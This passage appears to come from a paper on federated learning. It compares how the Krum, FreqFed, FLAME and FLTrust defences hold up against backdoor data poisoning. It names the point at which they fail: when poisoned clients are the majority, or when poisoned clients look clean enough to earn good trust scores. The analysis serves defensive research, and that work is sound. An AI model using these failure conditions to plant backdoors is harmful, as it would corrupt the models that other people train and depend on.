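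Krum and FreqFed, a relative of FLAME that clusters compressed updates, kept backdoor accuracy near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, and failed beyond that. FLAME would presumably fail at the same point, because the majority it keeps would carry the backdoor. FLTrust does not need a majority, but clients with poisoned data train mostly on clean examples, so their updates would probably earn good trust scores, and flagging them would mean flagging clients that had followed the rules.
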